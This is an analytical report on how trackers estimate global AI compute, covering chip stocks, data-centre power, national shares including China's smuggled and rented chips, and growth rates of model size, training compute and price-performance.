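Staff had based their original estimate on two large sites that Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Epoch AI estimates that these sites held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. That would be 41% of the original total but 74% of Amazon's. Staff may therefore have been about right on the two sites but overestimated how many chips Amazon had elsewhere.

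Omdia, the market research firm in the table, estimated that Amazon installed 1.3 million AI chips in 2024, including older models. The top of Epoch AI's revised range matches that estimate, but only because staff used Omdia's total to work out the highest plausible number of older chips. The bottom of the range is based on another firm's chart, which suggests about 200,000 older chips. The disagreement has little effect on the world total, since five of the older chips have about as much computing power as one H100.

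Estimates of Huawei's total computing power depend on the mix of chip models as well as the number of chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the newer 910C for 2025, while investment analysts at Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. Bernstein's total is only 13% lower, but it represents 30% less computing power under Epoch AI's conversion rates, which count a 910C as more than twice a 910B. Epoch AI's staff mostly followed SemiAnalysis, whose work was more detailed. The US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 may cover only chips made entirely in China.

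### Power as a second measure

The AI Index puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts (GW), close to New York State's peak demand. This figure is based on the same chip counts. The chips' rated maximum power adds up to 11.8 GW, which Epoch AI multiplies by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and losses in power equipment.

The unfinished quarter also affects this total. Completing it as before and using the lower count of Amazon's chips would raise chip power to about 12.6 GW and the full total to about 31 GW.

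Elsewhere, Epoch AI uses a lower multiplier, saying that a data centre typically draws roughly twice its chips' rated power. This would lower the AI Index total to about 24 GW.

Epoch AI's data centre database offers a partial test. It estimates the power and computing capacity of large AI sites over time, partly from satellite images and company statements. Epoch AI says the 80% intervals for these estimates generally extend by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment, excluding cooling and other uses.

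Epoch AI puts New Carlisle's total power at about 1.1 GW and its computing capacity at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. If all the site's chips are Trainium2s, it has about 1.04 million of them. Their combined power rating would be 0.52 GW, and the site's total power would be 2.1 times that. This is only a rough check, because Epoch's staff may have used the site's power to help estimate how many chips it has.

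The figures Epoch AI used for Grok 4's emissions imply a higher multiplier for Nvidia's H100, about 2.4, so the right multiplier seems to vary by chip and site. Multipliers from 2.1 to 2.5 would put the AI Index total between 25 and 30 GW.

The Uptime Institute, an outside group that studies data centres, projected that generative AI would draw 5 GW for computing equipment by the end of 2025, or 6.5 GW with an allowance for cooling and other overheads. The AI Index figure is about four and a half times as high.

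Part of the gap arises because the Uptime Institute estimates the power systems actually use, while the AI Index gives the maximum they could draw. But if chips averaged 75% of their maximum power, as Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4, the AI Index figure would still correspond to about 22 GW. Chips that are idle or not yet installed could explain some of the rest, as could AI systems that aren't generative. The forecast may also have been too low, since it was made before the end of a year in which chip sales grew very quickly.

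Epoch AI also works in reverse, estimating chips from power. OpenAI has disclosed the total power of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, staff assume OpenAI added Nvidia models in roughly the proportions Nvidia sold each year, and use the power each model needs once it is in a server. If each chip needs more power than staff assume, Epoch AI underestimates the electricity that the world's data centres need and overestimates the number of chips OpenAI has.

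## Why do countries' shares of AI compute differ between trackers?

Epoch AI's data puts about 75% of known AI computing performance in the United States and 15% in China. A count of the places where customers can rent AI chips puts China first, while a count of data centres puts it fourth, behind Germany and the United Kingdom. These measures use different units, and none is a full record of where the world's AI chips are.

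The performance figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), whose list of large sites later became Epoch AI's GPU clusters dataset. Oxford University researchers counted the rental locations, and TIME reported their count in 2024. The data centre count is Cloudscene's, from Stanford HAI's 2026 report. ChinaTalk has estimated compute for China alone, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

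| Measure | Unit | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's GPU clusters, March 2025 | H100-equivalents at known sites | 850,000 | 110,000 | European Union: 50,000 |
| Oxford cloud count, 2024 | Cloud regions that rent out H100s | 8 | 0 | – |
| Cloudscene, 2025 | Data centres of any size | 5,427 | 449 | Germany: 529; United Kingdom: 523 |
| ChinaTalk, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents in the country or rented abroad | Not estimated | 2.8 million | Not estimated |

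The figure for China in the last row is 25 times the figure in the first. Pilz and colleagues added up only the sites they could find, while ChinaTalk tried to estimate every chip nine months later.

### Adding up known sites

A GPU cluster is a set of AI chips on one campus. To enter Epoch AI's dataset, a cluster needs chips suitable for AI and at least 1% of the performance of the largest cluster known when it began operating. For sites after 2024, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) sets the minimum at the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. Staff calculate a cluster's performance by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, or they use the owner's figure for the whole site.

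Pilz and colleagues found most sites by searching Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer". A language model picked out the names of possible sites from the results, and people checked them. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for sites in China and Hong Kong. A company can easily keep a site out of the data by never mentioning it in public.

The result covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. The known sites in the United States, China and the European Union add up to about 1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's later sales data, as printed by Stanford HAI, gives a world total of 9.6 million for the end of March 2025, so coverage was probably near 10%.

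The dataset's coverage varies by owner and chip. According to Epoch AI, it has 43% of Meta's chips, 20% of Microsoft's and none of Apple's. It has 20–37% of all H100s, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips Nvidia made for China. The missing TPUs probably make the American share too low, and the missing Nvidia chips make the Chinese share too low, but nobody knows whether these errors cancel out.

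The 2% figure can understate how much of China's compute the dataset covers, because Chinese announcements often give a site's total performance without naming its chips. Such a site adds to the dataset's total for China but not to its count of any chip. Pilz and colleagues found that their total for China was 10–20% of an estimate by IDC, a market research firm, in every year from 2020 to 2024.

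Changes in a dataset's coverage can distort a country's trend. Between 2023 and 2024, the dataset's coverage of China rose from 10% to 20%, so China's compute grew 3.5 times in the dataset but only 1.7 times in IDC's estimate.

With so few sites, adding one large site can also change the shares. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis had slightly more computing performance than all known Chinese sites combined. If Pilz and colleagues had missed it, the American share would have been 70% instead of 75%, and the Chinese share 19% instead of 15%.

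The largest change in the data is in China's share, which rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to 15% by March 2025. Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the rise was real or came from their low coverage.

Better searching in China probably doesn't explain at least the later part of the rise, because the dataset's coverage of China stayed between 12% and 14% from 2020 to 2022. But Pilz and colleagues found no similar totals for other countries, so they may have missed more American sites in those years. China's share also depended heavily on Sunway OceanLight, the world's leading AI supercomputer in June 2021 according to the dataset. It provided almost a third of China's known performance at the end of 2021, and without it China's share would have been about 31%.

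### Two ratios from one dataset

The gap between the United States and China also depends on the number format. Pilz and colleagues give both countries' totals in two units.

| | United States | China | United States ÷ China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP per second | 9.1 × 10^20 | 1.9 × 10^20 | 4.8 |
| H100-equivalents | 850,000 | 110,000 | 7.7 |

The shares of 75% and 15% are based on the first row. For the second row, Pilz and colleagues took each site's speed in the lowest-precision format its chips support, down to 8 bits, and divided it by the H100's 8-bit speed. Because an H100's 8-bit speed is twice its 16-bit speed, a site with only a 16-bit figure counts for half as much as it would in a 16-bit comparison.

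That probably happened to many Chinese sites, because their owners often report a single performance figure. Dividing China's 16-bit total by the H100's 16-bit speed gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents instead of 110,000. The same change raises the American total by only 8%, to about 920,000. Pilz and colleagues say the American total is almost nine times China's, which doesn't match either row.

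### Planned sites and later versions

The dataset also lists unbuilt sites. Pilz and colleagues excluded these from the country shares, along with doubtful reports and possible duplicates, leaving 470 of 825 entries. Others have used the full list.

TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks the United Arab Emirates second, with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, and China seventh, with 400,000. The next table compares TRG's totals with the largest entries that Epoch AI labels "Planned".

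| Country | TRG's total (H100-equivalents) | Planned sites among the largest entries |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 million | 36.6 million |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million | 22.5 million |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 7.1 million |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 5.1 million |
| France | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |
| India | 1.2 million | 1.1 million |

Almost all the compute in this ranking is therefore in sites that did not yet exist. About half of the American total comes from a single rumoured Meta campus, which Epoch AI labels "Unlikely". The total for the Emirates probably counts some capacity twice, because it has separate entries for a 1-gigawatt project and the 5-gigawatt campus that contains it. For many of these sites, Epoch AI's staff knew only the planned power capacity and completion date, and they call the resulting performance figures very rough estimates.

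TRG's ten countries add up to about 79 million H100-equivalents, roughly four times all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The United States has half of that total, but this share mainly reflects which countries had announced the largest projects. Voronoi (2025) published nearly the same figures and concluded that the United States had almost half of global compute.

TRG's ranking also lists more clusters in China (230) than in the United States (187), but the United States is far ahead in the total performance of working sites. Most Chinese clusters must therefore be much smaller than the largest American ones.

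Outsiders can't reproduce China's share exactly because Epoch AI removes the names of Chinese sites from the public file and rounds their figures to one significant digit. A site with 1,400 chips appears to have 1,000, and one with 1,600 appears to have 2,000. Epoch does this because Chinese owners might otherwise take down the public information it relies on. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* used 482 clusters from a later version of the file and got 77.6% for the United States and 10.8% for China. Rounding, new sites and a different choice of entries could all have contributed to the lower Chinese share.

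Epoch AI renamed the dataset from "AI Supercomputers" to "GPU Clusters" because many of the sites do other work or lack the networking for the most demanding AI training. It now describes the dataset as deprecated and recommends its database of frontier data centres for information on individual sites. The 75% and 15% shares are still widely available, but they describe the first half of 2025.

### Counting places to rent chips

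For OECD.AI's compute data, the OECD uses information from seven cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Exoscale, a smaller European provider. The method has five steps:

1. Software asks each company's API for its cloud regions and the availability zones in each region. A zone is the smallest location a customer can choose, and may contain several data centres.
2. For each zone, the software retrieves the types of computer on offer and the AI chips in them.
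3. The OECD puts each chip model in one of four tiers. Tier 1 chips can train, fine-tune and run AI models, tier 2 chips can fine-tune and run them, tier 3 chips can only run them, and tier 4 chips can't do AI work.
4. Each zone gets the tier of its best chip.
5. The OECD adds up the zones in each tier for each country. It also calculates what share of the country's zones are in that tier.

The calculation doesn't use the number of chips. A country with 10,000 H100s in a single zone would count as having one tier 1 zone, while a country with three zones of one H100 each would count as having three, although the first country has over 3,000 times as many chips.

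The OECD can't fix this with the same data, because the companies' interfaces show only whether a chip model is available. The Oxford researchers found that cloud companies treat the number of chips in each region as highly confidential.

The tiers are also broad. Nvidia's A100 and B200 are both in tier 1, although Epoch AI counts one B200 as nearly eight A100s. Google's TPU v3 appears in both tier 1 and tier 2, so it is unclear how to grade a zone whose best chip is a TPU v3. The V100 is in tier 2, so a zone full of V100s counts as unable to train models, although V100s powered the world's leading AI supercomputer in 2019.

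A country's percentage of zones in tier 1 needs to be read as carefully as its total, because it doesn't reflect how many zones the country has. A small country with one zone gets 100% if that zone has an A100, which puts it in tier 1. A country with 25 of its 50 zones in tier 1 gets 50%.

The OECD's 2025 working paper *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* counts cloud regions, which are larger than zones. According to *The geography of AI compute*, also from the OECD, the data came from the websites and customer interfaces of nine companies that together receive over 70% of global spending on public cloud services.

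OODA Loop lists the nine cloud providers as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, OVH, Hetzner and Exoscale. The current method adds Baidu but leaves out Huawei, OVH and Hetzner. The OECD plans to add Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave.

One region can contain several zones, so a country's count could rise when the OECD switched from counting regions to counting zones, even if no company had installed a new chip. Figures from the two methods are therefore not comparable. The OECD's *AI Compute* overview still describes the older count of regions. Leaving out Huawei probably lowers China's count, and leaving out OVH and Hetzner may lower the counts for France and Germany, where those companies are based.

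A 2023 pilot study of six companies found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, 101 of them in OECD countries. Only 13 OECD countries had chips suitable for training advanced models, and another four had chips that could run models but not train large ones.

In the Oxford study, whether China or the United States ranks higher depends on which chips are counted. China had more cloud regions with GPUs, but eight American regions had H100s for rent and no Chinese region did. TIME notes that China may still have had H100s, since the study shows only that no cloud company said it was renting them out there. A company with smuggled chips has a reason not to advertise them.

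The count also leaves out government supercomputers and chips that companies keep for their own use. For example, xAI's Colossus was the largest AI site in the world when Pilz and colleagues did their study, but it would not count toward the American total if xAI used all of it for its own models.

These counts are better suited to showing whether a country has any AI chips at all, which matters to a university that wants to rent chips nearby or a regulator that wants authority over cloud companies. Later Oxford data, reported by the NZ Herald, showed AI computing hubs in only 32 countries and none in more than 150. India had at least five hubs and Japan at least four.

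### Counting data centres and supercomputers

Cloudscene's figures are the least informative about AI because they count data centres of any size, some of which may have no AI chips. Stanford HAI warns that the counts don't reflect size, computing capacity or use, and advises particular caution about the ranking of countries below the United States.

Counts of data centres don't reflect size, so a site with 200,000 AI chips and a small building full of email servers both count as one. China has 449 data centres, 80 fewer than Germany, yet its known GPU clusters have more than twice the computing power of those in the whole European Union. Data centre counts also put the United States ahead of China by 12 to 1, a larger lead than most other measures show.

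The Top500, a ranking of supercomputers, measures performance with a test that suits scientific computing better than AI. The test uses 64-bit numbers, while AI models mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Microsoft's Eagle is only 1.3 times as fast as Japan's Fugaku on the Top500 test. With 8-bit numbers, Eagle is nearly seven times as fast, because it has AI chips and Fugaku doesn't.

Entry to the Top500 is also voluntary. Running the test takes time that a company could spend training models, so many large commercial systems never appear. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid attention and American sanctions. A fall in China's share of the list after 2022 is therefore not evidence that China was building fewer supercomputers.

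Shares by number of systems and by capacity differ on this list too. According to the World Bank, middle-income countries other than China and India have 3% of the 500 systems but only 1% of their combined capacity.

### Estimating all of China's compute

ChinaTalk starts from chips instead of sites. It divides the compute available to China into four parts and estimates each one separately, in H100-equivalents.

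| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk puts the total at about an eighth of the world's compute, but dividing it by Epoch AI's world total of 20 million gives 14%, or about a seventh.

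Adding up the four low figures and the four high figures gives almost exactly the range for the total. That range would be right if all four estimates were likely to be too low or too high together. If their errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the 90% range would be narrower, roughly 2.2 million to 4 million.

Legal imports are the most certain part, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Nearly half of this compute comes from the H20. Huawei accounts for 78% of the compute from Chinese designers. ChinaTalk took the import and Huawei figures from Epoch AI, so the two organisations' agreement on them is not independent evidence.

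ChinaTalk used an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. For 2025, it ran a simulation, which gave a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. The median had been 240,000, but it rose by 30% after news broke of a criminal case over an alleged plot to send billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China in servers made by the American company Supermicro.

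Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total for the two years higher, at 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates, one based on chips that reportedly went missing on their way to legal buyers and the other on the number of sellers in China and how much each sold.

Publicly alleged cases of chip diversion add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the two largest account for about 90% of that. Most of these allegations have not been proven in court. Staff assumed that about a quarter of the diverted chips had been publicly reported, but thought the share could be from 10% to 80%.

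ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates of smuggled compute differ partly because they assume different mixes of chips. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that a larger share were Nvidia's new B200s and B300s, so its average smuggled chip has about 1.7 times the computing power of an H100, compared with 1.4 times in ChinaTalk's estimate. For 2024, ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as one H100. Epoch AI's reading of the CNAS model gives 103,000 H100-equivalents, because about a third of the chips were older A100s.

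Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's total. ChinaTalk estimates them by adding up known projects, mainly in Southeast Asia, and applying a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. The high end would be nearly half of the world's AI compute.

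### Checks on the estimate for China

In a second article, ChinaTalk estimated China's compute from the work its chips have to do, and also got 2.8 million. The two writers didn't compare results until they had finished. The second calculation has four steps:

1. Running AI models for users takes about 237,000 H100-equivalents at any moment.
2. Chips used for this work are busy 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000 of them.
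3. Training new models takes another 128,000, which brings the total to about 558,000.
4. Only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment. Dividing 558,000 by 0.20 gives 2.8 million.

The result depends on the last step, which assumes what share of the chips is in use. A share of 30% gives 1.9 million, and a share of 10% gives 5.6 million. ChinaTalk considers the whole range plausible, so the close match with the first estimate is partly luck.

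The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes idle chips, because of the second step and a similar allowance for training. About 271,000 chips are busy at an average moment. If those are 20% of China's chips, the total is only about 1.4 million.

An official figure gives some support to the first estimate. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, cited by a reader of ChinaTalk's article, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. If this refers to 16-bit numbers, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million without rented chips. If it refers to 8-bit numbers, it equals 0.8 million H100s, which is below even ChinaTalk's range for chips inside China.

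ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later gave the two articles' result as roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million, a much narrower range than the uncertainty in either article.

### Location, ownership and access

Pilz and colleagues assign compute to the country where the chips are. They warn that the owner may be from another country, and that customers elsewhere may use the chips over the internet. But Epoch AI's own summary of the study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, describes the United States as "owning" 75% of the compute.

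The distinction matters most for chips that Chinese companies use abroad. ChinaTalk's largest example is a site in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and Oracle, an American cloud company. If Oracle owns the chips and ByteDance rents them, the site counts toward a different country under each rule.

| Rule | Country credited |
|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Malaysia |
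| Who owns them | United States |
| Who uses them | China |

*人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), a paper by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, adds another possible criterion, the home country of the company that designed the chips. By that test, nearly every site with Nvidia chips, including those in China, would depend on the United States.

Shares based on access can add up to more than 100%. ChinaTalk puts China's share at 14%, but points out that American customers could probably rent many of the same foreign chips as Chinese customers, so other countries' shares could total more than 86%.

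Epoch AI estimates that China has 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled compute and describes this as roughly a third of the country's total, which suggests a total of about 2 million. ChinaTalk's total is larger, but it includes chips rented abroad, which Epoch AI leaves out. Without those chips, and with Epoch AI's figure for smuggling, ChinaTalk's total would also be 2 million.

ChinaTalk's 14% and the 15% found by Pilz and colleagues are similar only by chance, since the first includes a million H100-equivalents of rented chips outside China and the second is based on 16-bit speeds. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's estimate gives China about 9% of the world total at the end of 2025. Measured in H100-equivalents instead of 16-bit speeds, China's share of the known clusters in March 2025 was at most 11%.

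On 30 April 2026, Epoch AI added its estimate of smuggled Nvidia chips to its data on who owns the world's AI chips. China's share is therefore higher in versions from after that date than in earlier ones, even if China acquired no chips in between.

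## Do trackers agree on how fast models and hardware are growing?

Trackers agree that AI chips and training runs are growing quickly, but their yearly rates differ a lot. Epoch AI alone has published growth rates for training compute from about 3 to nearly 10 times a year, depending on the models and years it included. Trackers disagree on whether models are still getting larger. Stanford HAI reports a plateau, while in Thompson's table, leading models are several times larger than those of 2023.

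### Model size

According to Stanford HAI's 2026 report, parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years. The report warns that leading labs have stopped publishing theirs, so models have probably grown more than these figures show.

A chart of published model sizes flattens if the developers of the largest models stop disclosing parameter counts. Suppose three companies' best models have 0.5, 1 and 2 trillion parameters, and each company doubles its model the next year. The largest model now has 4 trillion parameters. But if its developer keeps the number secret, the largest published size is still 2 trillion, so the chart shows no growth even though every model doubled in size.

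Something similar has happened with real models. Google's Switch had 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021, and so did DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest open-weight model in Li's study, in April 2026. The main exceptions are Grok-3 and Grok 4, with 3 trillion each.

The growth reappears when estimates are included. *How Language Models Have Scaled*, a personal web page, lists the largest models over time. It mistakenly gives their sizes in millions, an error corrected in the table below.

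| Model | Release | Parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | Published |
| Switch | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | Published |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.76 trillion | Estimate |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 2.5 trillion | Estimate |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3 trillion | Estimate |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6 trillion | Estimate |

The record grew by a factor of 3.4 in the 26 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4, or by a factor of about 1.8 per year. Thompson's estimate of 10 trillion for Claude Mythos Preview would raise the record further.

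These estimates are too rough to give a reliable rate. If the figures for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 could each be wrong by a factor of two, the true change could be anything from a 7% fall to a 3.3-fold increase per year. An error that made every estimate too high by the same factor would not affect the growth rate.

Some of the growth may also come from Thompson's method. Thompson estimates model sizes partly from test scores, so the estimates will tend to rise with scores, even if the improvement came from better training. In *Inside language models (2020–2026 archive)*, Thompson acknowledges that models with more parameters don't necessarily perform better, and describes an older chart of models by size as redundant for that reason.

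Li's test of factual knowledge doesn't rely on that assumption, and its revised estimates also rise, from about 620 billion parameters for GPT-4 to 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5. But the test is sensitive to scoring choices, so it is better evidence that models grew than of how fast they grew.

Training compute offers another check on model size, because it depends on active parameters multiplied by training tokens. At Epoch AI's current estimate of 5 times a year, compute grows 125-fold in three years. Meta trained Llama 2-70B on 2 trillion tokens in 2023, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about 33 trillion in 2026, roughly 16 times as many. If the leading labs increased their data by a similar factor, they must have used the remaining eightfold increase in compute on larger models, reinforcement learning, or both. Model size could have completely plateaued only if reinforcement learning used nearly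 all of that eightfold increase.

The answer also depends on whether a tracker counts total or active parameters. GPT-3, released in 2020, used all 175 billion of its parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters. Total parameters grew ninefold between these two models, but active parameters fell by almost three-quarters.

### What grew 3.3 times a year

The highlights and chart in Stanford HAI's chapter on research and development give 3.3 times a year as the growth rate of the world's stock of AI chips. The chapter's overview instead says that the computing power behind notable models has grown at roughly this rate since 2022, which a reader would probably take to mean training compute. Most AI chips probably aren't used to train leading models, since Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute goes to users other than the leading labs.

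The mistake matters because growth compounds, so a rate about 50% higher gives a result about eight times as large after five years. Over that period, training compute would become 391 times as large if it grew 3.3 times a year, and 3,125 times as large if it grew 5 times a year, which is Epoch AI's rate for leading language models.

Even for the stock of chips, 3.3 isn't the rate that the chart's own numbers give.

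| Year | Stock at start (million H100-equivalents) | Stock at end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.28 | 1.57 | 5.6 times |
| 2024 | 1.57 | 6.88 | 4.4 times |
| 2025 | 6.88 | 17.07 | 2.5 times |

Growth averaged 3.9 times a year over the three years. Complete data for late 2025 would bring the total to about 20 million and raise that year's growth to 2.9 times.

The difference arises because Epoch AI calculated the 3.3 figure by fitting a trend to the computing power sold in each quarter, not to the running total (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). The running total leaves out chips sold before 2022, so it starts close to zero and grows faster at first.

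The sales trend has a similar problem in early 2024, when the data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begins. In Epoch AI's January 2026 data, total sales rose 73% between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, while combined sales for Nvidia and Google rose 30%. The rest of the increase came from companies that were already selling AI chips but had not yet been included in the data.

Growth also slowed between 2022 and 2025, which a single rate for the period doesn't show. In October 2026, Epoch AI's Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported that quarterly sales of computing power had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. They grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation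 of chips, Rubin.

Someone forecasting chip sales would do better to start from growth of 2.5x a year than from 3.3x. Over five years, the lower rate gives 98-fold growth, a quarter of what the higher rate gives.

Growth rates also vary with the start date and the unit. Epoch AI has estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew 2.3 times a year from 2019, a period that includes several years before the boom. In November 2026, it reported that the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year by 8-bit speed, but 4.6 times by its new index of how well chips run AI agents. Both figures cover the same chips, but the second is higher because the index also includes memory and communication, which had improved faster than arithmetic speed.

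### Training compute by subset and start year

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for the top five language models at any time has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is a factor of 4 to 6 each year.

Measured growth rates depend on which models and dates are included. Except where marked, the rates below come from a 2024 Epoch AI analysis that uses data up to May of that year.

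| Models | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2 times |
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times |
| Notable | From 2010, as reported in September 2025 | 4.4 times |
| Top 10 | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9 times |
| Top 10 | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times |
| Top 10, without two AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times |
| Top 10, with them | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3 times |
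| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times |
| Top 10 language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times |

The rate of 9.5 for language models is the easiest to misread, because much of that growth was catching up and couldn't continue at the same pace. Language models were small compared with other AI models in 2017, and developers scaled them up quickly until they were among the largest of any kind, around the time of GPT-3. OpenAI's widely quoted 2018 finding of a doubling every 3.4 months also described an early period of unusually fast growth.

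Including two DeepMind game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, lowers the growth rate for the top 10 since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3. Both used far more compute than other models of their time, mostly to simulate games, so including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Epoch AI left them out of its preferred estimate because they are unlike most modern models. Stanford HAI also reports 3.3 for chips, but the match is a coincidence.

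The growth rate also depends on how frontier models are defined. Epoch AI used to select models whose compute was well above the average for a two-year window. With that rule and the same data, growth from 2010 to May 2024 would have been 3.7 times a year instead of 5.3. Epoch AI's pages differ on whether a frontier model has to be in the top 5 or the top 10, but this has little effect on the trend. When its staff tried every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20, the rate stayed between 5.2 and 5.4.

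Growth rates are much less certain when estimated over short periods. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4 times a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8. That interval is wide enough to be consistent with either a slowdown or an acceleration.

Comparing record-setting models can't quickly show whether training compute grows 4 or 5 times a year either. Epoch AI started from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and projected the largest model's compute for March 2023. Growth of 4 times a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP, and growth of 5 times gives 3 × 10^25. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25, falls between them. Extending the calculation to Grok 4 in July 2025 gives 3.5 × 10^26 at the lower rate and 1.1 × 10^27 at the higher one. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26, which implies growth of 4.3 times a year since GPT-3.

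Missing data may be starting to affect compute figures, as it did parameter counts. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. Either growth has slowed, or a company has trained a larger model without disclosing enough for an estimate.

Gaps in the data also cause a small inconsistency in Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth. For the top models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips in a training run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of a run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Multiplied together, these imply that compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, but direct estimates of compute show growth of 4.2. Epoch AI had chip counts for some models and training times for others, so each rate describes a slightly different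 group of models. When it used only models with all three figures, the product was 4.3.

Longer training runs help explain how training compute can grow faster than the number of chips in the world. If runs keep getting longer at the same pace, a fivefold increase in compute each year needs only about 3.3 times as much hardware. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about the same rate.

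The leading labs have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing faster than the world total in 2026, and thinks they could hold a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend more closely on how many chips the world produces, so the growth rate of chip sales would be a better guide to future training compute than it is now.

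### How much computing power a dollar buys

Estimates of how long chip performance per dollar takes to double range from 1.5 to 5.1 years. Both the lowest and highest estimates come from *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), a study by the research group AI Impacts. The study gives the time needed for a tenfold improvement. Multiplying that by 0.301 gives the doubling time, so 17 years for a tenfold improvement is 5.1 years for a doubling.

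The last column below shows how many times more performance a dollar would buy after five years at each rate.

| Study | Chips | Number format | Period | Doubling time | Gain in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, retail prices | Cheapest per unit of speed, from 352 GPUs | 32-bit | 2011–2020 | 5.1 years | 2.0 times |
| AI Impacts, retail prices | Same source | 16-bit | 2015–2020 | 3.0 years | 3.2 times |
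| AI Impacts, retail prices | Same source | 16-bit, combined operations | 2015–2020 | 1.5 years | 10 times |
| AI Impacts, release prices | Cheapest per unit of speed | 32-bit | 2007–2020 | 3.8 years | 2.5 times |
| Epoch AI, earlier study | 470 GPUs | 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years | 4.1 times |
| Epoch AI, latest | 24 AI chips, weighted by sales | Adjusted for number of bits | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 7.3 times |

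Chip performance that costs $100 million today would cost about $51 million in five years at AI Impacts' 32-bit rate, $24 million at the rate in Epoch AI's earlier study and $14 million at Epoch AI's latest rate.

All of the variation within AI Impacts' retail data comes from number format. The third row covers chips that multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, which Nvidia's specialised AI circuits do very quickly. Those circuits were new at the time, and AI Impacts thought 16-bit performance might be catching up as designers gave it more space on the chip. A slow 32-bit trend is therefore a poor guide to the cost of training AI. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) calls for the same caution, because it uses Epoch AI's data but measures every chip by its 32-bit speed.

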